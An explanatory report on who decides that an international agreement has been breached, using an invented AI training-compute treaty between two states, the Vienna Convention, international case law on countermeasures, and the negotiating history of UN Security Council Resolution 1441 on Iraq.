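# Who decides that an international agreement has been broken: the Iraq inspections, Security Council practice and AI agreements

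## What has to be decided before an agreement can be enforced?

Many international agreements oblige a state to do something and threaten consequences if it does not. Arms control treaties, ceasefires and resolutions of the United Nations Security Council can work this way, and an agreement between governments to limit the training of artificial intelligence (AI) systems might well do so too. Before anybody can carry out the threat, somebody has to decide that the state has failed to comply, and drafters often do not specify who. The best-known dispute over such a text came in 2002 and 2003, when governments disagreed about who could declare Iraq in breach of Security Council Resolution 1441. The problem is older than that dispute and also arises outside the Council.

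Take an invented case. State A and State B sign an agreement of one sentence: neither will train an AI model with more than 10²⁶ floating-point operations "or face serious consequences". (Floating-point operations, FLOP for short, are arithmetic steps that a chip performs, and their total is a common measure of the size of a training run.) A year later A announces that B has broken the agreement. Satellite pictures show a new data centre in B. A's analysts believe that it holds 20,000 AI chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second, and that the chips ran for 150 days. Chips in a training run spend part of their time waiting for data, so the analysts assume that these worked at 40% of their rated speed:

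20,000 chips × 10¹⁵ operations per second × 0.4 × 12,960,000 seconds ≈ 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations

B answers that its chips ran at 30%, which lowers the total to about 7.8 × 10²⁵. It adds that it trained two models in that building, each well under the limit.

### From the rule to the response

Enforcing even this small agreement takes five steps. The first is the obligation, which is the sentence the two states signed. The second is the evidence, which consists of the pictures, the chip count and perhaps electricity records. The third is a finding of fact, in which somebody uses the evidence to state what happened without judging it, such as "this data centre performed 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations between March and August". The fourth is the determination that those facts amount to a breach, including how serious the breach is. The fifth is the consequence, which comes only after the determination.

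B's claim about 30% is a factual one that an inspector with accurate machine logs could settle, but no inspection could settle the claim about two models. If the inspector confirmed that B trained one model, copied it, and kept training the copy under a new name, everybody could agree on every operation the chips performed and still disagree on whether B trained one model above the limit or two below it.

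Arms control practitioners have long distinguished gathering evidence from judging compliance. *Witness for the Prosecution*, Ifft's article on the international bodies that oversee arms control treaties, defines "monitoring" as the gathering of data and "verification" as a judgment, made at the political level, on whether a party is complying. In everyday use, "verification" covers both. This report uses "verifier" only for the body or system that gathers and checks the evidence. According to Ifft, inspectors may report an "ambiguity" but not a "violation". This makes their work in the field less confrontational. It also reflects the limits of what they can know, because a judgment on compliance may need information from many sources besides a visit to one site on one day.

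Better technology helps with the evidence and the facts. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) describe six ways to check what large clusters of AI chips have done: security features inside the chips, network taps, power sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and ordinary intelligence work. They think states could eventually become confident in such checks, though much of the hardware has yet to be built or tested under attack. They also raise a case that no sensor can resolve, in which the suspected party refuses to cooperate. Negotiators have to write a rule for this case, which could presume a violation from the refusal, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or define the refusal as a procedural violation in its own right.

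### What the clause leaves open

In the invented clause, A and B have not settled what counts as a breach, who the determiner is, what procedure the determiner must follow, or what the consequences are. The determiner is the person or body whose decision that the agreement has been broken triggers those consequences.

The standard determines how serious a violation must be, and sometimes whether an act is a violation at all. Dorf (2003), in *Is Iraq in "Material Breach" of Its Obligations Under the U.N. Resolution?*, explained the first part with a contract for computer keyboards. A supplier promises a thousand keyboards a month for three years, and in the sixth month it delivers three days late. It owes the buyer compensation, but the buyer cannot end the contract, because the breach is not "material". If the contract said that any delay of more than one day was a material breach, the buyer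 could end it. Treaty law has its own definition of material breach, which somebody must also apply. Ifft sorts arms control violations by seriousness: late or mistaken paperwork, violations of little substance that become politically important, and violations that could alter a strategic balance. A training run of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations, against a limit of 10²⁶, could fall into any of these categories, depending on who classifies it.

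An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) argued that intrusive verification does little good if policymakers cannot tell permitted activity from prohibited activity. Its example was a proposed treaty to end the production of nuclear material for weapons after a certain date. Production before that date would remain lawful, so finding a stock of plutonium would not by itself show a breach. The negotiators of the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty faced a similar question and openly chose to ban nuclear explosions but not preparations for them. Ifft reports that even clear evidence of preparations does not justify a request for an inspection. If A and B followed that model, B could stockpile chips without breaching their agreement.

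A precise standard still leaves open who decides whether a party has broken it. A and B might add a definition that counts all training that builds on the same model as one run. That would answer B's argument about two models, but each could still apply the definition for itself and reach the answer it prefers. Dorn and Scott (2000), in *Compliance Mechanisms for Disarmament Treaties*, argue that a respected body should first make an objective determination, since the alternative is a verdict by individual governments, usually unfriendly ones. Governments have resisted this. In the negotiations on the Chemical Weapons Convention, the United States insisted that the treaty's organisation should not vote on whether a party was complying. Ifft accepts that in principle each party makes this decision for itself, but asks how Bolivia is supposed to assess technical claims about Iran. Leaving the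 judgment to each state favours the few that have satellites and large intelligence services.

Suppose A and B set up a joint commission with three members from each side, which decides on breaches by majority. The vote on B's data centre is three to three. What happens next depends on the default rule, which determines what follows when the deciding body reaches no decision. B avoids the consequences if they need a majority, but faces them if they begin thirty days after a complaint unless a majority stops them. Where either side can produce a deadlock, the outcome depends largely on the default rule, so negotiators are probably making a mistake if they spend months on a commission's membership and give little time to its default rule.

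The Cold War commissions in which Washington and Moscow discussed compliance show what a forum can and cannot do when it has no way to break a deadlock. Ifft calls them generally effective, and notes that the one for the START treaty on strategic weapons produced more than a hundred agreements and joint statements. *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (Roberts, 2001) quotes a US secretary of defense who described an earlier one, the Standing Consultative Commission, as "a diplomatic carpet under which Soviet violations have been continuously swept". These descriptions can both be right, because two governments that want to clear up a misunderstanding need only a place to meet, but a government that denies a real violation will not agree to a finding against itself.

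The last thing to decide is the consequence of a breach. "Serious consequences" could mean a diplomatic protest, an export ban or an air strike. Dorn and Scott found that very few treaties, in disarmament or any other field, provide for specific penalties. In Dorf's contract example, a material breach gives the buyer the option of ending the contract but no duty to do so. Whether there was a breach and what to do about it are therefore separate decisions, which may need separate deciders. Drafters can merge them through automaticity, which means that consequences follow from a breach without any further collective decision. But someone still has to establish that the breach took place. A and B would need to specify whether the trigger, the event or decision that opens the way to consequences, is the training run itself or a decision by the commission that the run occurred and broke the limit.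 If it is the run itself, each state will decide for itself whether the trigger has occurred.

### A standing determiner: the Security Council

States already have a body with the power to decide on threats to international peace, and a written procedure for doing so. The Security Council has fifteen members. Five are permanent (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), and the General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms. Under Chapter V of the United Nations Charter, all member states agree to accept and carry out the Council's decisions.

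The Security Council's strongest powers come from Chapter VII of the United Nations Charter. Under Article 39, the Council decides whether a situation amounts to a "threat to the peace, breach of the peace, or act of aggression". If it finds one, it may recommend a course of action or impose measures short of force under Article 41, such as cutting trade, transport or diplomatic relations. It may use force under Article 42 if it considers those measures inadequate. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself against an armed attack until the Council has taken the necessary measures.

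A Security Council decision on anything other than procedure needs nine votes in favour and can be vetoed by a vote against from any permanent member. An abstention does not count as a veto, as the United Nations' *Vote and Majority Required* explains, so a permanent member that dislikes a text can abstain rather than block it. Resolution 2504 of 2020 passed although four of the five permanent members abstained, according to *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement* on the website The Procedure of the UN Security Council. Elected members can also block a decision if seven of them withhold their votes, since only eight votes then remain. Procedural decisions need nine votes and cannot be vetoed, though Security Council Report's *UN Security Council Working Methods* records early disagreements over which matters were procedural.

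The Charter's drafters gave the decision to the Security Council and set a voting rule, but they left the standard open. As an opinion writer in The National (2026) pointed out, the Charter doesn't define a threat to the peace, and in practice the power to define one is inseparable from the interests of the five states that hold the veto. Article 39 also doesn't mention the breach of an agreement, and a treaty violation and a threat to the peace can each occur without the other. The Council chooses the consequences case by case. If it lacks nine votes in favor or a permanent member vetoes, it makes no determination and imposes no measures.

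If A took its complaint about the data centre to the Council, the result would depend heavily on who B was. A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, but the Charter has no such rule for Chapter VII. If B were a permanent member, it could therefore veto a finding that its own conduct threatened the peace. If B were a close ally of a permanent member, that member might veto the finding on its behalf.

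### Iklé's question

Even a body that could rule on violations under clear rules and without a veto might not deter cheating. The American strategist Fred Iklé raised this problem in a RAND Corporation study, *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements* (1960), and in a Foreign Affairs article, *After Detection – What?* (1961). Governments were then negotiating over a ban on nuclear tests, and the debate was mostly about seismographs and inspections. Iklé thought it neglected what happens after a violation is detected. A government tempted to cheat compares what it would gain with what others will do once they know. If it expects to discourage, dodge or absorb their reaction, even a very high chance of getting caught will not stop it.

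In Roberts's summary, Iklé then considered the possible reactions to a violation and found most of them weak. The world's public soon forgets. The injured country may not want to endanger larger policies over a violation that has already happened. Military steps that only restore the situation before the agreement are a poor deterrent, because a violator gains if it goes unnoticed and is no worse off than if it had never signed if it is caught. Iklé called this bargain "heads you lose, tails we're even". He concluded that deterrence required going beyond restoration, so the injured side had to be visibly willing to pay for more defence and risk a sharper arms race. The public also had to see the evidence as authoritative and impartial, or governments would not find the support to act on it.

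Peh and Park argue in *The Role of Detection in Nuclear Non-Proliferation Regime* that people who cite North Korea's bomb as proof that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty failed overlook one of the treaty's critical functions, which is to detect such programmes. Iklé should not be read as showing that detection is worthless, since it at least lets other states prepare, but this does not refute his claim about deterrence. Roberts reviewed the following forty years, in which the United States had joined more than thirty arms control measures. He found many more tools for responding to violations, but few cases in which anyone had restored compliance without a change of regime. He also noticed that states rarely rally against cheating that does not threaten them. Middle Eastern governments had shown little interest in North Korea's violations, and East Asian governments had shown little in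 Iraq's.

Iklé worried that a proven violation would go unanswered. He gave less attention to the opposite failure, a response to a violation that nobody has properly established. Roberts wrote in 2001 that Iraq's illicit weapons programmes posed a real military threat. Two years later the United States led an invasion of Iraq, and Ifft notes that no weapons of mass destruction were found afterwards. Readiness to respond is dangerous if the wrong party decides whether a violation has occurred, or if nobody does.

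Drafters who know all this still leave out who decides whether an agreement has been broken, often because the parties would not agree to the text otherwise. A state that expects to accuse others wants to make that judgment itself, while a state that expects to be accused doesn't want its accuser to make it. Both can sign a text that names nobody. Dorf read Resolution 1441 as this kind of compromise, between permanent members of the Security Council who wanted different things from it.

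## Who decides on a breach when the agreement does not say?

If an agreement does not specify who decides whether it has been breached, general international law still applies. Most of its rules on what happens after a breach are in the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The convention sets out what a state may do about a breach and how it must notify the other parties, but it does not appoint anyone to decide whether a breach took place.

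### What the other parties may do

Article 60 defines a material breach as either a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not permit or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The second test concerns the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. In Dorf's keyboard contract, a delivery three days late was too minor to end the deal. Read literally, Article 60 is harsher. A training run of 1.04 × 10²⁶ operations exceeds a limit of 10²⁶ by only 4%, but the limit is the whole purpose of the agreement between A and B, so exceeding it would be a material breach.

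If one side materially breaches a two-party treaty, the other is entitled to invoke the breach as a ground for ending the treaty or suspending all or part of it but, like Dorf's buyer, does not have to.

Suppose instead that the agreement had ten parties and B broke it. The other nine could suspend or end the treaty, either between themselves and B or among all ten, but only if they agreed unanimously, so a single ally of B could stop them. A party "specially affected" by the breach could suspend the treaty between itself and B without the others' consent. Any innocent party could also suspend its own obligations towards all the others if a material breach of the treaty "radically changes the position of every party". Disarmament treaties are the usual example, because each state disarms on the understanding that the others will. A cap on training runs would probably also qualify, so one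 government could release itself from the cap based on its own view of the facts.

Under Article 45, a state can also lose the right to invoke a breach if, after learning the facts, it agrees that the treaty continues or behaves as though it does. A government that learns of a violation from a secret source and keeps quiet for years to protect that source therefore risks losing this right.

Any provision the treaty makes about breach overrides these rules. Lawyers disagree on whether Article 60 applies to Security Council resolutions. Kirgis (2002), in *Security Council Resolution 1441 on Iraq's Final Opportunity to Comply*, thought the Council had treated its earlier resolutions as sufficiently like treaties, while Brollowski (2010), in *Submission to the Chilcot Inquiry*, denied that resolutions and treaties are equivalent.

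### Notice, objection and conciliation

Articles 65 to 68 of the Convention set out the steps A must follow to suspend the agreement because of B's data centre. A must notify B in writing of what it proposes to do and why, then wait at least three months, except in cases of special urgency. If B raises no objection, A may go ahead by sending B a formal instrument, which A can revoke before it takes effect.

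B will almost certainly object. The two must then seek a solution by the peaceful means listed in Article 33 of the UN Charter, such as negotiation, mediation or arbitration, all of which need B's cooperation. If twelve months pass without a solution, Article 66 of the Vienna Convention lets either side start conciliation by writing to the UN Secretary-General. Each side appoints two conciliators, and those four choose a chair. The commission then has twelve months to report, and its conclusions on the facts and the law do not bind either party. Disputes over peremptory norms, the few rules from which no treaty may depart, can go to the International Court of Justice instead.

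If B objects within a week of A's notice and the appointments take four months, the report arrives about 28 months after the objection, whereas the training run took 150 days.

The procedure also has a gap. Under Article 65(5), a state that has not given notice may still do so in answer to another party that demands performance or accuses it of a violation. So A could stop complying and cite B's breach only when B complained.

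### Where the United States and China stand

The United States signed the *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969) in April 1970, but it is not among the 118 parties listed on the United Nations' page for the Convention. President Nixon urged the Senate to approve the treaty in a message printed in the U.S. Senate's *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1971), but the Senate has never done so. The American Society of International Law's *Benchbook on International Law* (2014) quotes the State Department's position that many of the Convention's provisions are customary international law. Custom binds states because they generally follow it and accept it as law, even if they have not signed a treaty.

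China joined the Convention in 1997 with a reservation to Article 66, so it has not accepted compulsory conciliation. The Soviet Union made a similar reservation in 1986, insisting that all parties to a dispute must consent each time, and Russia's entry still carries it. Other governments objected that a state should not accept the right to end treaties while rejecting the procedure that checks that right. The United Kingdom told the Soviet Union in 1987 that it did not regard Part V of the Convention, which contains Article 60, as in force between them. It said the same would apply to any later reservation of the same kind, which would include China's. The United States also objected, complaining in 1971 that Syria's rejection of conciliation undermined "the principle of impartial settlement", although the United States has never bound itself to that procedure either.

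When an agreement does not say who decides on a breach, customary law fills part of the gap. Since 1971 the International Court of Justice has treated the definition of material breach in Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties as largely customary. In 1997 Hungary and Slovakia agreed before the Court that Articles 65 to 67 at least generally reflect custom, and the Court proceeded on that basis. But the European Court of Justice held in *Racke* (1998) that the specific procedural requirements of Article 65 are not custom, and in 2006 the International Court said in a case between Congo and Rwanda that Article 66 is not custom either. If an agreement between the United States and China did not say who decides, each side would therefore have a right to respond to a material breach and a duty to act in good faith. There would be no conciliation commission and probably no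 fixed waiting period.

### Judging for oneself, at one's own risk

Without a judge, the parties have to apply the law themselves. Leo Gross, in *States as Organs of International Law and the Problem of Autointerpretation* (1953), called this "autointerpretation" and distinguished it from a decision. A and B may each act on their own count of B's models, but neither count binds the other side.

An arbitration about airline schedules shows how far a state may go in acting on its own reading of an agreement. The dispute in *Case concerning the Air Service Agreement of 27 March 1946* (1978) arose from Pan Am's plan to fly from the US West Coast to Paris, moving passengers from a Boeing 747 to a smaller 727 in London. France refused because it read its 1946 agreement with the United States as allowing a change of aircraft only on the territory of the two parties. Pan Am flew anyway. On 3 May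 1978, French police surrounded the 727 at Orly airport and told the captain to return to London without unloading.

The next day the United States proposed binding arbitration. It also began to retaliate. American regulators first ordered two French airlines to file their schedules and then issued an order that would have stopped Air France's three weekly flights between Los Angeles and Paris via Montreal. The order never took effect because the two governments signed an arbitration agreement on 11 July, the day before the order was due to start.

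The tribunal held by two votes to one that Pan Am could change aircraft in London, provided the service was continuous. It then advised unanimously that the United States had been entitled to retaliate. It reasoned that, unless a treaty creates some other mechanism, "each State establishes for itself its legal situation vis-à-vis other States". A state that believes another has violated an obligation may respond with countermeasures, meaning acts that would normally be unlawful but that the other side's violation excuses. They must not involve force and must be roughly equivalent to the alleged breach. The arbitrators admitted that they could judge this equivalence only very approximately, and one of them, Paul Reuter, had serious doubts about it. The tribunal also warned that retaliation can escalate, but found no rule against retaliating during negotiations. Once a tribunal is able to act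 and to order interim measures, states largely lose the right to start new countermeasures.

The United States turned out to be right about Pan Am, so the arbitrators never had to say what happens when a government retaliates and is wrong about the breach. The International Law Commission, the UN's expert body for codifying international law, answered this in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. According to the Commission's commentary, *Countermeasures*, a state that relies on its own assessment "does so at its own risk" and may be responsible for its own wrongful conduct if the assessment was mistaken. Honestly believing that the other state broke the agreement does not excuse a state that was wrong.

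Unlike suspension under Article 60, countermeasures leave the treaty fully in force. The injured state temporarily withholds performance to induce the other state to comply, not to punish it, and must resume once the other state complies. It need not withhold the same obligation that the other state broke. Before acting, it must call on the other state to comply, give notice of what it plans and offer to negotiate, though it may take urgent steps to protect its rights, such as temporarily freezing assets. It must also stop if the violation has ended and the dispute is before a court with power to bind both sides. The Security Council does not count as a court for this purpose. Parties can also give up these rights by treaty, as members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) did when they agreed to seek authorization before retaliating.

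A government can also respond without a breach through retorsion, the Commission's term for unfriendly acts that violate no obligation, such as cutting voluntary aid or imposing some kinds of embargo. If no treaty obliges A to sell chips to B, A can stop selling them as soon as it becomes suspicious, without having to prove a breach. The law of breach therefore constrains a state that controls something its rival needs much less than it appears to.

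### What courts decided afterwards

Judges have sometimes reviewed a finding of breach years after it was made. In the *Namibia* opinion of 1971, the International Court of Justice upheld a finding by a political body, the UN General Assembly. South Africa governed the territory then called South West Africa under a League of Nations mandate that had no termination clause. In 1966 the General Assembly declared that South Africa had failed to fulfil its obligations and ended the mandate. The Security Council later called South Africa's continued presence illegal and asked the Court what legal consequences this had for other states.

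South Africa argued that the Assembly was not a court and could not find that it had breached the mandate. The Court disagreed and advised, by thirteen votes to two, that South Africa had to withdraw. It reasoned that the right to end a treaty for material breach comes from general law, so the right exists even if the treaty does not mention it. It also reasoned that the United Nations had inherited the League's role as supervisor of the mandate and could therefore pronounce on South Africa's conduct, and that requiring a court ruling first would have left no remedy against a fundamental breach. Judge Fitzmaurice dissented, denying that the Assembly had any such power.

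*Namibia* is good authority for letting a political body determine a breach, but only where that body already supervises the arrangement. A and B have no supervisor, so neither could rely on *Namibia* to give its own declaration of breach the same standing as a supervisor's. The opinion did not remove South Africa from the territory, and Namibia became independent only in 1990.

The *Gabčíkovo-Nagymaros* case (1997) concerned a state that acted on a breach before it had happened. In 1977 Hungary and Czechoslovakia agreed to build a system of dams on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, citing environmental dangers, and Czechoslovakia began building an alternative that would divert the river on its own territory. On 19 May 1992 Hungary announced that it would end the treaty six days later. Czechoslovakia diverted the Danube that October.

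The Court held that Hungary had been wrong to abandon its share of the work. Czechoslovakia's diversion of the river was also a breach, but building the structures that made it possible was not. Hungary's notice in May was therefore premature, because there was not yet a breach to invoke. Hungary had also weakened its case because its own earlier violations had helped to bring about the conduct it complained of. As the Commission recounts in *Countermeasures*, the Court rejected Czechoslovakia's defence of the diversion as a countermeasure. It found the diversion disproportionate because Czechoslovakia had taken sole control of a shared river and deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water. Both states had acted unlawfully, and the treaty was still in force.

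The timing of this judgment would matter for limits on AI training. A data centre large enough for a forbidden training run resembles the unfinished diversion works. If the agreement bans only the run, the other side cannot lawfully end the agreement while the centre is under construction. Negotiators who want the option to act earlier have to ban the preparations too.

Greece made a different mistake in the case that the country now called North Macedonia brought against it. In a 1995 Interim Accord, Greece had promised not to object if its neighbour applied to join international organizations under the provisional name "the former Yugoslav Republic of Macedonia". In 2008 Greece opposed its neighbour's admission to NATO. Greece argued in court, among other things, that its neighbour had materially breached the Accord first, and that Greece's objection was in any case a lawful countermeasure.

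In 2011 the Court found, by fifteen votes to one, that Greece had broken its promise. Greece had proved one violation by its neighbour, an army unit's use of a symbol that the Accord prohibited, but the Court did not consider this a material breach. The countermeasures defence also failed. A countermeasure must respond to the other side's violation, and the use of the symbol had ended in 2004. Greece had not shown that its objection four years later was a response to it.

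The Court could hear both disputes only because the parties had accepted its jurisdiction. Hungary and Slovakia did so by a special agreement in 1993, and Greece and its neighbour did so in the Accord.

### "Which it considers necessary"

Some treaties explicitly leave the judgment to each party. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) allows a government to take action "which it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests in certain situations, including war or another emergency in international relations. Lawyers call such a clause self-judging. It gives a state more latitude than a silent treaty does, because what the state considers necessary is itself part of the legal test. When a treaty is silent, a state's view that another party cheated is provisional, and the state is liable if a court later disagrees.

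The wording matters. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the International Court applied a treaty that allowed measures "necessary" to protect essential security interests. It contrasted this wording with the GATT formula and held that it could decide for itself whether the American measures had been necessary.

Even the stronger wording leaves judges some role, because states must perform treaties in good faith. Djibouti sued France after a French judge refused to hand over the file on the death of Bernard Borrel, another French judge. The treaty let France refuse any request it considered likely to harm its security or other essential interests. In 2008 the Court accepted that this gave France wide discretion, but still checked whether France had used it in good faith. It found that the reason for refusing, which concerned intelligence documents in the file, fell within the clause,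 but that France had broken a separate duty to tell Djibouti its reasons.

A WTO panel ruled in *Russia – Traffic in Transit* (2019) on Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. It held that the existence of an emergency in international relations is an objective fact for judges to establish. Russia could largely define its own security interests, but it had to state them clearly enough to show that they were genuine, and its measures had to have at least a plausible connection to the emergency. The panel found that Russia met both requirements.

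The United States has long maintained that the GATT clause leaves a panel nothing to review. In 2022 several panels rejected that defence of its steel and aluminium tariffs because they found no emergency of the kind the clause requires. The United States refused to accept the rulings and appealed to a WTO appeals body that had no members, which left the rulings without binding force. Where the parties have a court and will follow its rulings, good-faith review can expose a pretext, but it is unlikely to catch a government that sincerely misreads ambiguous evidence.

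### Opposite determinations

Suppose A decides that B's training run was a material breach, suspends the agreement and starts a larger run of its own. B denies the breach, calls A's suspension the real violation and suspends the agreement too. Each government can give legal reasons for its actions, but at most one can be right about who broke the agreement first. The limit on training no longer restrains either government, even though nobody with authority over both has found that anyone exceeded it.

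No general rule obliges states to let a third party decide whether an agreement has been broken. The International Court of Justice can hear a case only if both states have consented. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom accepts the Court's compulsory jurisdiction, with exceptions. The United States ended its own acceptance in the 1980s. The United States and Russia accused each other for years of violating the treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which ended in 2019 without a binding ruling on either accusation. Even a judgment may not settle a dispute quickly. The Court told Hungary and Slovakia to negotiate a way of carrying out their treaty. Slovakia asked for a further judgment in 1998, and the request was still pending when Slovakia dropped it in 2017.

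## What did Resolution 1441 say about who decides?

Parties to a treaty often have nobody above them to rule on a breach. In Iraq's case, the Security Council had imposed the disarmament obligations and had the power to decide whether Iraq had met them. But after the Council adopted Resolution 1441 on 8 November 2002, by fifteen votes to none, governments disagreed about whether the resolution reserved that decision for the Council. The disagreement goes back to two older resolutions.

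After Iraq invaded Kuwait, the Council adopted Resolution 678 on 29 November 1990. The resolution authorized the states cooperating with Kuwait's government to use "all necessary means", the Council's usual phrase for military force, to uphold its demands on Iraq and restore peace and security in the area. The allies fought the 1991 Gulf War on this authority. Kirgis pointed out that the Council had still not rescinded it in November 2002.

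Resolution 687, of 3 April 1991, set the ceasefire terms. Iraq had to give up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its longer-range missiles, and let inspectors verify this. In paragraph 34 the Council decided to take further steps, which Kanetake (2018), in *United Nations Security Council Resolution 1441 (2002)*, treats as evidence that enforcement remained the Council's responsibility. Iraq ended all cooperation with the inspectors in 1998. A year later the Council created a new inspection body, the UN Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), to work alongside the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The United States and Britain held that a material breach of the ceasefire terms could revive the 1990 authorization, so it mattered who could declare one.

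### What the paragraphs leave open

Resolution 1441 has fourteen operative paragraphs, the numbered ones in which the Council acts, and seven of them concern who decides. The Iraq Inquiry's *Development of UK Strategy and Options, September to November 2002*, part of the official British report of 2016, gives the fullest account of how they came about. It draws on telegrams and minutes from the time.

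In paragraph 1 the Council decided that Iraq "has been and remains in material breach" of its obligations, a determination it was entitled to make. In paragraph 2, "while acknowledging paragraph 1", it gave Iraq "a final opportunity to comply" and set up a tougher inspection regime. If the finding in paragraph 1 stayed in force, an Iraq that failed to comply would be continuing a breach the Council had already found, and nobody would have to make a new finding unless the final opportunity had set the old one aside.

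British officials disagreed about this. Stephen Pattison, who had run the Foreign Office's UN department, argued to the Inquiry that the finding still had effect (*Witness Statement by Stephen Pattison*). He said the Americans had made sure of this late in the negotiation by inserting "remains" and "while acknowledging" in place of "is still" and "notwithstanding". Michael Wood, the Foreign Office's Legal Adviser, thought the later paragraphs showed that the Council had decided to deal with any continuing breach itself. In October the foreign secretary, Jack Straw, had told his French counterpart not to worry about the words "material breach" in paragraph 1, because they were "a matter of historical fact".

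Paragraph 3 gave Iraq thirty days to submit a "currently accurate, full, and complete declaration" of its weapons programmes. The declaration also had to cover chemical, biological and nuclear work that Iraq claimed was civilian. Sergei Lavrov, then Russia's ambassador to the UN, called thirty days unrealistic for the civilian programmes and worried that an omission could put Iraq in breach.

His worry came from paragraph 4, which said that "false statements or omissions" in the declaration "and failure by Iraq at any time to comply with" the resolution and cooperate fully "shall constitute a further material breach". The "and" could mean that a breach required both a false statement or omission and a failure to cooperate, or that either was enough. The two sponsors explained it differently within days of each other. According to the Iraq Inquiry, the American ambassador, John Negroponte,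 told the other permanent members that an omission "on its own would not constitute a material breach". Straw told the House of Commons on 7 November that false statements "or omissions or failure to comply" would amount to a material breach. Requiring both may not have protected Iraq much. Paragraph 3 demanded a complete declaration, so any omission was arguably also a failure to comply.

Paragraph 4 then sends the breach to the Council "for assessment in accordance with paragraphs 11 and 12". It is hard to tell what the Council still had to assess, because the first half of the sentence already makes the conduct a material breach. "Assessment" could mean confirming that the conduct occurred, judging how serious it was, or choosing a response, but it doesn't obviously mean a vote.

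Paragraph 11 required the heads of UNMOVIC and the IAEA to report immediately any interference with inspections and "any failure by Iraq to comply with its disarmament obligations". Read literally, this meant that inspectors had to judge whether Iraq had failed to comply, as well as report facts. Hans Blix, who headed UNMOVIC, did not want to be the one deciding between war and peace. In October, British diplomats recorded his position as being that the inspectors would report and the Council would decide on the consequences. That left open who would determine whether Iraq had failed to comply. At a British cabinet meeting on 7 November, somebody suggested that inspectors would report the facts and the Council would judge what they meant, but this is not in the resolution.

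Paragraph 12 commits the Council to meet immediately when it receives a report "in accordance with paragraphs 4 or 11", to "consider the situation and the need for full compliance". Under paragraph 11 the inspectors report, but paragraph 4 doesn't specify who does. The "or" suggests that someone other than the inspectors could send a report under paragraph 4, and Kanetake takes it to mean that individual states could. But paragraph 4 itself says that reports are to be made in accordance with paragraphs 11 "and" 12, which suggests that they must come from the inspectors. Paragraph 10 also supports this reading, because in it the Council asks governments to pass what they know to the inspectors, who then report the results to the Council.

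The other difficulty in paragraph 12 is the word "consider", because the Council could meet and consider the situation without deciding anything. A single veto could leave a breach by Iraq without consequences if the resolution required a decision, but if it required only a meeting, each government might be free to act on its own judgment when the Council deadlocked. Two days after the vote, Kirgis noted that the text had no rule for what would follow if the Council met and did nothing. It also had no rule for cases where a state believed Iraq was failing to cooperate but the inspectors disagreed.

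In paragraph 13 the Council "recalls, in that context," that it has repeatedly warned Iraq of "serious consequences". Diplomats widely understood "serious consequences" to include armed force, but Kirgis observed that the paragraph is a reminder of past warnings and does not authorize anything. The words "in that context" tie the warning to the Council meeting provided for in paragraph 12 without making the consequences depend on what the meeting decides.

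### From "all necessary means" to "consider"

The first joint American and British draft, of 25 September, was much less ambiguous. It listed the same failures by Iraq as paragraph 4 does and provided that such a breach "authorises Member States to use all necessary means". The clause required no further Council decision and didn't specify who would determine whether Iraq was in breach, so any government could have decided that for itself and gone to war. Jeremy Greenstock, Britain's ambassador to the UN, had already judged such language "simply a non-starter" with China, France and Russia.

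France proposed two stages in its informal draft, which Kanetake compares with the others. The inspectors would report any "serious failure", and the Council would then consider the "needed steps". The draft contained no finding of material breach and no authorization of force. Russia's informal draft was similar and did not even use the word "decide" when it addressed Iraq.

On 16 October the Americans offered a compromise that President Bush had personally approved. They dropped "all necessary means" and added a promise that the Council would meet to "consider" the situation. Greenstock reported that Washington would not accept a text in which the Council explicitly took the decision on force, "but that did not mean that the Council would not take it".

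The next day, Straw recommended the new wording to Dominique de Villepin, the French foreign minister. He explained that in English political language "consider" was an active verb that implied a later decision, and that it was stronger than the French equivalent. He added that France could put its own interpretation on record when it voted. De Villepin agreed that there had to be some ambiguity and that Washington would not accept "decide". He also asked for the Council to consider "any necessary measures", but did not get that wording.

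Pattison, who worked for Straw, drew the opposite conclusion from the same word. He told the Inquiry that anyone familiar with UN texts would see that the drafters had picked "consider" to avoid "decide", and that paragraph 12 therefore did not require the Council to decide anything further. In a Commons speech on 25 November, quoted in Federal Union's *Jack Straw at the Chilcot enquiry*, Straw himself said that the resolution did not stipulate a second one and that no member had ever tabled a draft that did. The negotiating history is good evidence of what the sponsors told each side to win its vote, but weaker evidence that everyone had settled on one meaning.

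After 16 October the argument shifted to the wording at the end of paragraph 4. The table shows how it changed across the drafts that the Iraq Inquiry describes and an interim version recorded in Craig Scott's *Postscript on "The Serious Consequences of Word Games"* (2010).

| Date in 2002 | Proposed by | What the draft added to the "further material breach" clause |
|---|---|---|
| 25 September | US and UK | The breach authorizes member states to use "all necessary means" |
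| 23 October | US and UK | Nothing; a separate paragraph provides for a Council meeting |
| 1 November | US | The Council "shall convene" under paragraphs 11 and 12 |
| 2 November | France | Iraq's failure is a breach "when assessed by the Security Council" |
| Early November | US | The breach goes to the Council "for assessment" under paragraph 12 |
| Early November | US and UK | The same, under paragraphs 11 "or" 12 |
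| 7 November | US and UK | The same, under paragraphs 11 "and" 12 (adopted the next day) |

The French proposal of 2 November came closest to naming who would decide. It provided that there would be no further material breach until the Council had assessed Iraq's conduct. The American reply kept the word "assessment" but placed the assessment after the breach. Lavrov complained that this text created a casus belli, a ground for war, before any report had reached the Council. On 7 November he asked for a breach to be "reported and assessed by the Council", again without success. The Chinese ambassador, Wang Yingfan, said he was unclear what "assessment" meant in Chinese. The Americans answered that a further failure would be a material breach, but that it would lead to a Council discussion and not automatically to force.

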